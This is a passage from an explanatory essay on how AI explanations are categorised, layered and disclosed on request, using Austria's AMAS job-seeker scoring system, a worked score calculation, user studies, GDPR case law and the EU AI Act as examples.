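The expansion also shows that designers can lose part of a type's definition when they turn it into a formal condition. A responsibility explanation is meant to tell people who is involved in the system and whom to contact for a human review, but the listed condition requires only a recommendation from a system whose developer is known. The name of the company that built AMAS would meet this condition, but it would not help Harald find anyone at AMS to look at his case again.

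### Categories linked to actions

Explanations can also be sorted by what they allow people to do. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers in the United States. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose, and the teachers imagined using one to place pupils in courses. Everyone looked at a mock screen and described what they would want to know and do. The resulting catalogue links 12 categories of information to 60 actions.

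| Theme | Information categories |
|---|---|
| Model exposure | Variables behind the output; results with other inputs |
| Model creation | Technical specification; creators' assumptions; data sources |
| User environment | Trusted outside references; qualifications; other users' experiences; relationships with other users |
| User accountability | Ways to get support; consequences for the user; consequences for others |

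Seven of the twelve categories concern the people and institutions around the model. Participants mentioned outside references, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards, more often than anything else. They also wanted to know what colleagues had done with a recommendation. One doctor would have taken a pain specialist's rejection more seriously than a trainee doctor's. An AMS counsellor might likewise want to know how often experienced colleagues overrule a particular kind of score. This information could be recorded under usage in the Vienna scheme, but none of the listed subcategories would prompt anyone to include it.

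The catalogue also shows why a fact may be useless if readers aren't told what they can do with it. One teacher guessed that 95% accuracy was good, then asked what happens to the other 5% and whether they would know how to correct the mistake. The Vienna scheme would put the accuracy figure and the way to correct mistakes in different categories. Someone writing an explanation could use the catalogue to check that, for every fact, readers are told what they can do and where to find out how.

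Mansi and colleagues use "action" very broadly, counting changes in a person's mind, such as trusting a system more or understanding its variables. These changes make up 2,190 of the 2,660 actions recorded, or 82%. By this standard, almost any information is actionable. The actions were also hypothetical, since the screen did not respond and nobody had a real patient or pupil to deal with. No patients or pupils took part in the study. Professionals who already have a system on their screen may not ask why their employer bought it, and the catalogue has no category for that question.

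### What developers leave out

Developers are likely to write many explanations themselves, and an experiment suggests that they will neglect usage and context. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2026) analysed coursework by 194 graduate students, most of whom had work, internship or research experience in software or data science. The students had to explain a device that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They had to write a global explanation of the device and an individual explanation of a diagnosis. The analysis focused on global explanations for nurses and individual ones for patients.

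In the study, 66% of participants failed to place their explanations in the context of the larger system and its use. For instance, some reported the model's accuracy for different patient groups but did not tell nurses to be careful with the groups for which it performed badly. Few explanations told patients what the diagnosis meant for them or what to do next. One of the better ones advised a patient with a serious result to see an eye specialist urgently.

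All students received a written policy on explanations. In the first experiment, the researchers varied its length and stated purpose, which made little difference. In the second, compliance counted towards the grade. This helped with the larger context, mainly in the global explanations, of which 24% still had the problem, compared with 79% of the individual ones. Compliance also rose for almost all the policy requirements the researchers checked, but it remained low for some. Only 20% stated which personal data the system had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm.

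Nahar and colleagues judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on nurses or patients. The course had taught mainly technical explanation methods, and the students had no access to a clinic. A developer who has never seen the clinic cannot know what a nurse does after a positive result, just as the company that built AMAS could not know how counsellors would handle a score in a busy office. Headings for usage and context would at least show that this information is missing, but the experiment did not test such headings. The institution that uses the system would have to supply much of the content under them.

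### Chatbots and agents

The Vienna categories come from a scoring system and a wristband, and the actionability catalogue comes from two tools for specific decisions. A general-purpose chatbot has no such fixed task. If AMS gave its counsellors a chatbot, one counsellor might use it to summarise a file, another to draft a letter and a third to estimate a job-seeker's chances.

The chatbot's developer could write one explanation of the training data for all three, but could not describe AMS's procedures or its reasons for using the chatbot. System details would also be a problem. AMAS has a list of ten inputs, whereas a chatbot responds to whatever the counsellor types or uploads, and no single error rate would apply to the chatbot's summaries, letters and forecasts.

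The four categories still work if each explanation covers one use in one institution, such as drafting letters at AMS. The usage part would then have to include what counsellors must not do with the chatbot, because the software may not stop them from asking it for a forecast. Somebody who uses a chatbot at home chooses the purpose, and so decides part of the context. They still need to know who runs the service and what that company does with their conversations.

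Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can act on other software, raise further questions about what they may do without asking, what they have already done, and whether someone can undo it. Permissions and ways to reverse an action fit under usage, and responsibility for damage fits under context. A record of the agent's steps has no obvious place in the Vienna scheme, although it resembles the trace-based type in the Explanation Ontology. If an agent sent a job-seeker's file to the wrong employer, he and his counsellor would need this record first.

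## How an explanation is divided into levels of detail

A job-seeker who asks how AMAS reached her score could receive one sentence or a page of coefficients. A one-sentence explanation has to omit details, simplify them, or both. Omissions and simplifications mislead readers in different ways, so researchers have separate terms for them.

### Soundness and completeness

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed the terms "soundness" and "completeness" from formal logic to describe explanations. Soundness is how truthfully an explanation describes what the system does. Completeness is how much of what the system does the explanation covers.

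Suppose a counsellor tells a job-seeker that her health impairment lowers her score. This explanation is sound, because AMAS does make a deduction for an impairment, but it is incomplete, because it leaves out the other nine inputs. A colleague lists all ten inputs and says that each one changes the score by one point. His explanation is more complete but unsound, because an impairment counts about five times as much as being aged 30 to 49. The first counsellor could make her explanation more complete by covering the remaining inputs, while her colleague could make his sounder by giving the real weights, without adding any inputs.

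Kulesza and colleagues used the terms "soundness" and "completeness" only for explanations of how a program works. Schmude and colleagues also use them for explanations of usage and context, where the terms are harder to apply. For example, nobody can say what a complete account of an employment office's reasons would contain, and an explanation of those reasons is sound only if the office has stated its real reasons.

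### The music recommender experiment

To vary soundness and completeness separately, Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender and gave different people different explanations of it. Each participant first named five artists. The program searched the records of about 200,000 users of Last.fm, a service that logs what people listen to, for the 15 with the most similar taste, and picked 20 artists those users often played. It then ran those artists' most popular songs through 100 decision trees. Each tree applied a series of tests, such as whether a song was louder than a certain level, to predict whether the participant would like the song. The program put the songs with the most positive predictions on a playlist for the participant.

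Seventeen people aged 19 to 34 took part, none with a background in computer science. Each person listened to up to eight songs and had explanations on paper. After every song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the program had recommended it.

| Soundness / completeness | People | Explanation of how the program chose a song | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | 4 | Four of the 100 actual trees | All 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty, an overview of the whole process |
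| Medium / medium | 5 | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the certainty |
| High / low | 4 | Four of the 100 actual trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Low / high | 4 | One test on one feature, such as loudness | All 15 similar listeners, the certainty, the overview |

Everyone also had a full list of the song features the program could use.

The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting wrong statements about the program from correct ones. The group whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness got three of the four best scores, including, it seems, the top score of 8.4. Most of the medium group scored near the bottom, and people given sound but incomplete explanations also did badly. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to be the best compromise.

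Completeness seems to have helped more than soundness. More people understood how the program found artists when the explanations were more complete, but fewer did when the explanations were sounder. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the complicated sheets about the trees absorbed people's attention, noting that participants with these sheets looked at the overview about half as often as those with the simplest version. But one of the two groups with the complicated sheets never received the overview, so this comparison is weak. Better evidence is that people with the complicated sheets voiced uncertainty or asked for more details about twice as often as the others.

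Participants who received the simplest explanations along with the overview thought the effort was well worth it, far more so than the medium group or the group with sound but incomplete explanations. But they also gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them could not understand why loudness kept appearing on the sheets and energy never did. Her suspicion was justified, since the actual trees used several features. The group also wrongly rated its explanations as incomplete. Participants generally did not distinguish between accuracy and coverage, and their ratings for the two differed by only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale.

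With four or five people per group, one unusually attentive participant could change the ranking. The scoring also put some groups at a disadvantage. A participant in the medium group who accurately repeated the sheet's claim that the program followed a single path through one tree would have lost a point. This is fair in one sense, because an unsound explanation leads careful readers to false beliefs, but it means the score partly measures what the researchers put on the sheets. The experiment also had no group with low soundness and low completeness, although the paper criticises commercial products for roughly that kind of explanation.

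When users find full explanations too much effort, Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to reduce soundness and keep completeness. This may be good advice for a playlist, where a false belief about loudness does no harm. But a job-seeker who acts on an unsound explanation might appeal against the wrong thing, or give up on a course she could have had. A short, openly incomplete explanation seems safer for her than one that covers everything inaccurately.

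### How the Vienna set is graded

Schmude and colleagues refer to both principles in describing their 36 explanations of AMAS. They divided each category into topics, and each topic into a base level and two further levels. Each explanation is a question with a short answer in words or pictures, printed on an A5 sheet whose colour shows its category and level. Each category has nine sheets, which leaves room for three topics, such as features, model and examples under system details. An overview lists all 36 questions.

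The topic of features shows how the levels build on one another. The first level explains which characteristics AMAS uses and roughly how much they matter, the second gives their exact weights, and the third explains the calculation. Exact weights mainly make the explanation sounder, while the calculation makes it more complete, so a level doesn't represent a fixed amount of soundness or completeness. Higher levels aren't always harder to read either, since a third-level sheet on who is responsible for AMAS could be much easier than a second-level sheet full of coefficients.

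The paper has two inconsistencies that matter to anyone copying the design. One passage calls the levels base level, level 2 and level 3, while another calls them base level, level 1 and level 2, so "level 2" can mean either the second level or the third. The paper is also unclear about how many sheets participants received at the start. It mentions "the four base explanations", which would be one per category, but also describes them as the first row of explanations in each category. With three topics side by side, a row would contain three sheets, making twelve in total. Twelve seems more likely, because the instructions for Harald's case refer to several base explanations within system details alone. If so, participants started with a third of the material rather than a ninth.

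### Harald's score at each level

One of the study's tasks was to work out which group AMAS would put Harald in. Participants could estimate the answer from the rough weights or calculate it from the exact ones.

The base level gives a reader a general impression. Harald's apprenticeship counts in his favour. His age counts slightly against him, while his knee problems and gaps in employment count heavily against him. Low chances look plausible, but so do medium chances, because the medium group on the task sheet covers 25 to 66%.

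The company that built the model published the exact weights in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), which gives an equation for the short-term chance of a person who has just registered as unemployed. The equation starts from a constant, which represents a comparison group of young Austrian men who have no more than compulsory schooling, have worked steadily in the service sector and live in a region with a favourable labour market. It then adds or subtracts a coefficient for each way a person differs from this group.

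| Harald's entry | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Constant | +0.10 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| In work on less than 75% of days in the past four years | −0.74 |
| **Sum (z)** | **−1.16** |

Harald's gender, citizenship and work in the service sector add nothing, because he shares them with the comparison group. The task sheet also tells participants to enter zero for anything it does not mention, such as the regional labour market.

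The sum is not yet a probability. Logistic regression converts it with this formula, in which e is a constant of about 2.718:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

For Harald, e^1.16 is about 3.19, so his chance is 1 ÷ 4.19, or 23.9%. This is below 25%, so the correct answer in the study is "low".

Because of this conversion, a coefficient doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. Holl and colleagues calculate that an apprenticeship raises the comparison group's chances from 52 to 59%, a gain of seven points. The same +0.28 would raise Harald's chance by less than five points from 19.2%. A reader who stops at the second level has the right numbers but could easily misinterpret them.

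Harald's result is too close to the threshold for an estimate. If a reader rounds every coefficient to one decimal place, the sum is −1.1 and the chance is 24.97%. If he rounds to the nearest half, the sum is −0.5 and the chance is 37.8%, which puts Harald in the medium group. Small changes to his entries also make a difference:

| Change to Harald's entries | Sum | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.16 | 23.9% |
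| Production work instead of service work | −0.99 | 27.1% |
| Citizen of another EU country | −1.00 | 26.9% |
| Female | −1.30 | 21.4% |
| Aged 50 instead of 49 | −1.73 | 15.1% |
| Lives in the type of region with the largest deduction | −1.99 | 12.0% |
| Registered with AMS in two of the past four years, once for at least 180 days | −0.77 | 31.6% |

Some of these results would surprise most readers. Harald would score higher as a citizen of another EU country than as an Austrian, and his next birthday would lower his score by almost nine percentage points. Previous registrations with AMS raise the score, probably because people who register often, such as seasonal workers, have often found work again.

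The last row also raises a question about the task. Harald's story mentions extended periods of unemployment, so he would probably have registered with AMS before, but the instruction to enter zero leaves out any earlier registrations. With a more realistic record, he might not have been in the low group. Only someone who has the coefficients and knows how to use them can notice this.

### What the exact figure leaves out

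The 23.9% result is Harald's short-term chance of work, which is what the published coefficients predict. Group C depends on the long-term forecast, so the result is enough to rule out group A, but not to tell whether he is in B or C. It is therefore not AMAS's own classification of Harald, even though it looks like one. The task sheet puts all three groups on a single scale, although the study's mock newspaper article describes the two forecasts correctly.

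Harald might well have been in group B. Holl and colleagues report that, among people with a complete four-year record, only 4% of new cases fell into group C, and only 3% of new cases among men. After a year of unemployment, the proportion in group C was 45%. Harald has come for his first interview, so he would be an unusual case in group C. His prospects of retraining would look much better in group B.

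The equation also covers only a small part of the system. Allhutter and colleagues count 96 models, and the published coefficients belong to one of them. There is a model for each combination of two forecasts, four populations and twelve points during a person's unemployment. The populations differ in how complete people's records are, with separate models for young adults and for people AMS classes as having a migration background. Some rules bypass the models. For example, a person with a firm promise of a job automatically goes into group A, and nobody under 25 can be in group C.

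Even this one equation may not be what AMS would have used to score Harald. Holl and colleagues describe a table with 81,000 rows, one for every possible combination of entries, and a program that looks up each person's score in it. The equation can fill in the table, but Holl and colleagues add that AMS could improve the forecasts by using the share of earlier job-seekers in each row who found work. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers later clarified that the regression was meant to represent a procedure of this kind, which groups people with the same characteristics.

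The exact coefficients are thus sounder than the rough weights but still partly unsound, because they concern a different forecast and stand in for another procedure. An accurate third-level sheet would include these limitations, and it might also be easier to read than the equation. If AMAS took its score from a row of the table, Harald could learn how many earlier job-seekers had the same entries as he does and how many of them found work. That explanation would be sounder than a list of coefficients and would need no exponential function, so the most technical explanation isn't necessarily the soundest.

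### Grading by what a person can ask

The Vienna levels grade individual explanations. Engineers have also graded whole systems by the questions they can answer. IEEE P7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, has a scale of this kind for end users, which Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise as follows:

| Level | What the user gets |
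|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | General information on how the system works, including its data where relevant |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" in a specific case |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation |

A printed set of general explanations would be at level 1, however much detail it contained. Software that gives counsellors the reasons for each classification would meet the requirement for level 3, even if the reasons were only a few words long. To reach level 4, AMS would have to let people try out changes like those in the table of Harald's entries. This would be easy with a regression, because the program would only have to add up a different set of coefficients.

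The scale is useful for choosing between products, but it treats moving through questions in a particular order as progress. A job-seeker might prefer a good general description of how AMS uses her score over an interactive display of what would happen if she were ten years younger. As Winikoff and colleagues summarise the levels, none requires an institution to explain why it wanted the system.

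Winikoff and colleagues think the standard covers explanations in too little detail and propose their own scoresheet, which has no overall score. An assessor ticks the types of question a system can answer, such as "Why?", "Why not?" and "What if?". Separate entries cover how the system works, how well it works, and whether explanations include an indication of confidence. A buyer can see that one system lacks "Why not?" answers and another lacks error rates, without having to decide which gap is worse.

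The scoresheet also covers soundness, which is only implicit in the Vienna levels. Assessors rate the reliability of a system's explanations as low or high and record what the developers did to ensure it. Winikoff and colleagues trust explanations more if they come directly from the part of the system that makes the decision, or from a log of what it did. If they come from a substitute model, someone has to test whether that model agrees with the system. The AMAS equation would be a substitute model if AMS took its scores from the observed results of earlier job-seekers. An assessor would then want to know how often the equation and the table put the same person in different groups.

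This kind of scoresheet records that "Why?" answers exist, but it cannot organise explanations for readers. Someone still has to decide whether those answers should come before or after a description of the data.

### Who decides what is basic

Schmude and colleagues suggest, through an example about features, that the base level should hold whatever a reader needs to know to ask the next question. Someone who learns that AMAS uses certain characteristics will probably ask for their exact weights next, and then how the calculation works. This rule works well within a topic but not between topics. For example, a reader might sensibly ask whether people can appeal and where the data came from, but neither question leads to the other.

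The researchers chose to give each category the same number of sheets, which avoided ranking them. An office that instead allotted sheets by how many questions people asked about each category in the earlier interviews would have written many more on system details, and might have put more of them at the base level. But such counts miss whatever people did not think to ask about, which may be just as basic.

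Kulesza and colleagues suggest another order, starting with a concrete case and letting people "drill up" to the general account. Their participants consulted the sheets about individual songs almost every time and seldom used the overview of the whole process. Yet half of those who did use the overview described the process correctly, a higher proportion than for any other explanation. For AMAS, the base level would then show Harald's own result, and the general formula would come later. This order suits a job-seeker with a score, but citizens voting on a planned system would have to start from an invented case like Harald's.

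What people stand to lose by not knowing something seems a better guide when a system affects them directly. Harald can manage without the constant in the equation, but he needs to know what he would lose by being in group C and what he can do about it. The study spread the answers to questions like these across different categories and levels, which is reasonable for a test of how people find information. But in an employment office, someone who didn't think to ask could leave without knowing what he had lost.

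Under this rule, someone would still have to judge which losses matter, and the institution is not neutral. In a short text for its clients, AMS wrote that it expected to use its funds more efficiently. External organisations would look after people with low chances, to free up time for those with medium chances and for finding people jobs. AMS was open about this purpose, but it presented the change as a new service, when the most important fact for someone in group C is what he will no longer get. BMASGK's *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), a leaflet from the ministry then responsible for labour, presents a hope as if it were a property of the system when it introduces AMAS as a computer-based model for improving the support AMS provides.

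Accuracy figures are another example of how much depends on the choice of a single base-level sentence. In a letter to the organisation epicenter.works, AMS (2019) gave hit rates of around 80 and 85%. These figures are sound, but they cover only groups A and C, which together made up about 36% of new cases with complete records. AMS argued that group B has no hit rate because the system makes no clear prediction for it. A reader who saw only "80 to 85% accurate" would probably assume the figure covered everyone. When Achterhold and colleagues applied the model to young job-seekers in Vienna, they found it would misclassify more than 30% of them. That result may not hold for older people with longer records, but a young job-seeker would want to know it at least as much as the official figure.

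It would therefore make sense for institutions to let job-seekers and counsellors help choose the base explanations, and to have someone independent check the wording. Schmude and colleagues tried out their set of explanations on three pilot groups before the study, and an employment office could do the same.

Some information is missing from every level because the institution has not prepared it. In the same letter, AMS responded to a request for the weights in its long-term model, which decides who belongs in group C, by saying that documenting its other models in the same way as the short-term one would cost about 4,500 euros. That is less than 2% of the roughly 237,000 euros AMS had paid for the model's development. Without this documentation, neither Harald nor his counsellor could have checked whether he belonged in group C.

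## Why some explanations are given at once and others on request

In the Vienna study, everyone received the base explanations and had to ask for the rest. Designers and researchers defend this split by citing the limits of human memory, the norms of conversation, differences in what people already know, and the benefits of letting readers choose when to read more. Several of these reasons only support giving information in small portions, which an employment office could do without waiting for people to ask.

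### Limited working memory

The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s. It starts from working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Working memory can hold only a few unfamiliar items, with common estimates between four and seven. Long-term memory has no comparable limit, and someone who has learned how several items fit together can handle them as one.

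Sweller distinguishes intrinsic from extraneous cognitive load. Intrinsic load comes from the material and depends on how many elements a person has to consider together to understand it. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation, such as putting a diagram on one page and its key on another.

Working out Harald's score has a high intrinsic load because the constant, the four coefficients, the conversion formula and the thresholds mean little separately. The fact that he can have a wrong entry corrected makes sense by itself. Someone who reads all 36 Vienna sheets one at a time may get tired, but never has to keep them all in mind at once and can look back at a printed sheet.

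Cognitive load theory therefore gives a writer good reason to explain the weights before the formula. It doesn't follow that AMS should withhold the formula until Harald asks, because a counsellor could give him the same sheets in the same order without being asked.

A better reason to hold back some of an explanation is that users have limited time and patience. Observers in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) noted that users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence", and an AI expert described typical technical explanations as "complete information overload". Whoever writes an explanation therefore needs to choose its first sentence carefully, because it may be the only one people read.

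However, Anik and Bunt (2026) found in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* that revealing details step by step did not effectively reduce cognitive load. According to *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), one-line notices about the use of AI even required more visual attention from news readers, while detailed notices did not, plausibly because the short ones left readers unsure what the AI had done.

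### Saying enough and no more

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described the norms people follow when they cooperate in conversation. One is to give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Another is to be relevant. If a job-seeker asks when her course starts, the date is enough, and a history of the training budget would puzzle her.

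Explanations between people usually work this way too. Someone asks why, gets a short answer, and asks again if it was not enough. Springer's doctoral thesis, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (2019), also draws on the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who held that people give explanations when something differs from what they expected. An explanation nobody needed can therefore seem odd. A counsellor who opened an interview by explaining why the software does not discriminate against women might make a job-seeker suspect that it does.

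In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation and concluded that everyday explanations are selective. An event has many causes, but people name only one or two, depending partly on what they are comparing it with. Harald's low score is due to his gaps in employment if he is compared with a waiter who has worked without a break, but to his age if he is compared with a 29-year-old who has the same record. A counsellor cannot know which comparison Harald has in mind until Harald asks.

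Miller's point seems to be the best argument for answering some questions only on request, but it applies mainly to *why* questions. Harald needs to know that people in group C have less access to expensive training, even if he doesn't compare himself with anyone.

Grice's norm also presupposes a speaker who wants to help. A listener who trusts the speaker assumes that anything left out was unimportant. But an institution that wants to defend its system can follow the norm exactly and still choose the facts that suit it. Miller describes how people select causes, including their biases, but that description cannot determine what a public office owes the people it assesses.

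### What people already know

Beginners and experts need different explanations, and what helps one group can hinder the other. Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues call this the expertise reversal effect. In their experiments with trainees in electrical trades, beginners learned best from wiring diagrams with explanatory text built in. More experienced trainees did better with the diagram alone, because when text was included they had to read it and match it to what they already knew.

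Letting people ask for more detail on each topic suits them better than writing one version for novices and another for experts, because few people are experts in everything a system involves. A counsellor does not need to be told how AMS arranges a course, but may need help with the regression. A statistician who has just lost her job will understand the regression, but may need to be told how the course is arranged. Each would want a short explanation in one category and a long one in another.

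The drawback of giving explanations on request is that people have to judge how much they already know. A retiree who feels well informed by television programmes, like the one in the earlier Vienna interviews, sees no reason to ask for a second level but may need it more than others.

### Progressive disclosure

Interface designers have long faced a similar problem with menus and settings. They solve it with progressive disclosure, which means showing a little first and more when the user asks. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, trace it to the Xerox Star, a 1981 office computer, and to early word processors, whose designers hid advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes.

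The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen describes a classic experiment in *Progressive Disclosure*. In 1984, John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM blocked the advanced functions of a commercial word processor for one group of new users. This group learned to type a letter faster than beginners who had the full program, and did better on a comprehension test afterwards. Those with the full program spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the blocked version made impossible.

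This is good evidence about controls but weaker evidence about explanations, because a beginner can get stuck in the wrong menu, while a job-seeker who reads a sheet about training data loses only a few minutes. Carroll and Carrithers also did not let their beginners ask for the blocked functions, so the experiment shows the benefit of offering fewer functions rather than of providing more on request.

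Nielsen advises designers to put what people use most often on the first screen and the rest on a second, clearly labelled one. Frequency is a poor guide for explanations, since a job-seeker may only once in her life need to know how to object. Nielsen makes an exception for this kind of case and says designers should never hide price, requirements, risks or privacy terms, because people need them before they commit. His example of this mistake is an online shop that reveals a $24.99 shipping fee at the fifth step of the checkout.

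But he also recommends that AI systems give their answer first and its margin of error only on request. For Harald the two pieces of advice conflict, because his score is so close to a threshold that the margin of error could matter more to him than the score itself.

Nielsen recommends that designers use at most two levels, but the Vienna set has three. He estimates, without having measured it, that each further level halves the chance that people find the information there.

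The idea also comes from data visualisation. In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman summed up good practice as "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". On a digital map, for example, people see the whole country, move to a region, and then click on a town for its population. They can see that the town is there before they know its population. With a closed menu, people can't tell what is inside unless the label is good. The Vienna researchers' list of all 36 questions works like Shneiderman's overview, since readers can see which questions have answers before reading any of the answers.

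### The E-meter studies

Springer and Whittaker proposed progressive disclosure for AI explanations after two studies with the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It uses a linear regression trained on 6,249 short texts written by 164 people who had also rated their own mood. The program gives each of 600 words a weight and adds up the weights, much as the AMAS equation does with a job-seeker's characteristics. Its ratings are off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

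One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word as the person typed, green for positive and orange or red for negative. In the first study, 74 people recruited online watched both versions work on Latin filler text and predicted that the one with coloured words would be slightly more accurate, with an average rating of 4.57 against 4.24. They then used both to write about an emotional experience, half of them starting with each. Afterwards, 37 people preferred each version, and they trusted the two equally.

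Thirteen participants said the coloured words distracted them, but their answers to a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Springer and Whittaker suggest that a more sensitive measure might have found one. Another explanation is that the colours exposed the program's mistakes. One participant could not ignore that the program had marked "isolated", the word for their worst thought, as unimportant.

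Almost a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge wrongly believed that it considered the text as a whole. Both versions used the same word weights, but the shorter explanation left these people thinking the system was more capable than it was. A job-seeker who sees only a percentage might likewise assume that AMAS has taken her motivation into account, and so have less reason to ask about it.

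In the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students, though recordings failed for two of them. Half saw the coloured words while writing, and the rest saw them only afterwards, when they pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students wanted to see only the few most important words. Others objected that the program counted "I" as slightly negative, although psychologists have linked frequent use of it to low mood. Some assumed the rating was a simple ratio of green words to red ones, and were confused when a single word such as "angry" outweighed several mildly positive ones.

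One student pressed the button, saw the coloured words, and wanted to press it again to get "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". Springer and Whittaker built their proposal on this exchange. Each press of the button would reveal more:

1. At the start, the person sees only the overall rating.
2. The first press brings a sentence saying that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words.
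3. The second shows the few words that contributed most.
4. The third adds the remaining words.
5. Further presses explain how the researchers collected the data, or describe the model.

The sequence is sensible for someone who wants to understand one rating, but neither study tested it. The students pressed the button as part of a procedure, so their behaviour doesn't show how many people would press it on their own. Each press also gives more detail about the program itself, so a job-seeker could press the button five times without learning why AMS wanted the system or whether her counsellor may overrule it.

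### When people want an explanation

Springer's thesis contains two further E-meter experiments, on timing. In one, 41 people each used one of the versions. Springer counted the steps on the answer scale between each person's own view of the text and the program's rating. When the two agreed, people with coloured words rated the program's accuracy about 1.4 points lower than people with the gauge alone. Each step of disagreement shifted this difference by about 1.06 points in favour of the coloured words. At two steps, people with coloured words therefore rated the program's accuracy about 0.7 points higher (−1.41 + 2 × 1.06).

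So an explanation reassured people who were surprised by their rating and unsettled people who were content with theirs. The second effect is not a failure, because the E-meter often gets words wrong and people who noticed this had learned something true about it. If AMS withheld details because satisfied job-seekers might find mistakes, it would be putting the system's reputation ahead of their interests.

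In the other experiment, 53 people wrote two texts each, and the program paused three times per text to show them the coloured words for as long as they liked. They looked longest the first time, and most said their understanding had improved then. Later viewings made less difference. Viewing time was about 7% longer for each step of disagreement with the rating, on a four-step scale.

Springer concludes that designers should show explanations early on and whenever a result violates expectations. Neither kind of explanation requires a request. An office can explain the system at the first interview, and it can predict some surprises, such as a low score for someone with a degree. But Springer acknowledges that the stakes were not high for the E-meter's users, and when they are high, surprise is an unreliable trigger. After years of rejections, Harald may find being placed in group C entirely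 normal, though he would lose just as much by it as someone who was shocked.

### Layered notices and access on request

EU data protection law contains a similar tension between brevity and detail. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, organisations must present information about their use of personal data concisely and intelligibly, but the articles that follow require them to provide a great deal of it. Data protection authorities recommend layered notices, which put the essentials in a short text with links to the rest. Under their joint 2018 guidelines, the first layer should name the organisation, its purposes and people's rights, and mention whatever processing would affect people most or surprise them. The guidelines also require the full information to be available in one place.

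A layered notice differs slightly from an on-request explanation because the organisation has already published every layer, so a reader can open the last one at any time without help. Asking a counsellor for an explanation takes more courage, especially if the same counsellor makes decisions about courses.

The GDPR also provides for explanations on request. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to inform people without being asked, while Article 15 gives people access to their data and to information about its use if they ask. All three articles use the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but they apply at different times. Before a decision, an organisation can only describe the system in general, whereas afterwards it can also explain what happened in a particular case.

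*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes the long dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions such a right only in Recital 71, which is part of the introductory text and not binding by itself. But Article 22 gives people a right to contest an automated decision. State and colleagues argue that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons and rules behind it, so an organisation that explains as little as possible does not meet its obligations.

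### Dun and Bradstreet Austria

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified how intelligible an explanation under Article 15 must be. The case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator turned a customer away because of a poor automated credit score. The contract would have cost her 10 euros a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). She wanted to know how the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had calculated the score.

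According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that she can tell which of her data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling her how much the result would have changed with different data might be enough.

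Dun & Bradstreet also could not refuse just by citing trade secrets. A company that considers the information secret must submit it to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

Under the ruling, people who ask for a more detailed explanation should not necessarily get a more technical one, contrary to a common assumption. If AMS answered Harald's request with the regression equation, the explanation would be detailed but would still fail the Court's test. A list showing what his score would have been with a different age, occupation or employment record would come much closer to passing. After the 2025 Austrian judgment on AMAS, though, he could not have relied on Article 15 to demand the list.

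### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, could help people in Harald's position because it applies even when the system does not decide alone. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

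The list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. AMAS would probably have qualified, if its regression counts as an AI system under the Act. In the Vienna scheme's terms, Harald would then receive information about usage as well as system details, but he could not demand to know why AMS wanted the system.

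Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and in its recitals the legislators cite late technical standards and a heavier burden than expected as reasons. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems under Chapter III now start on 2 December 2027.

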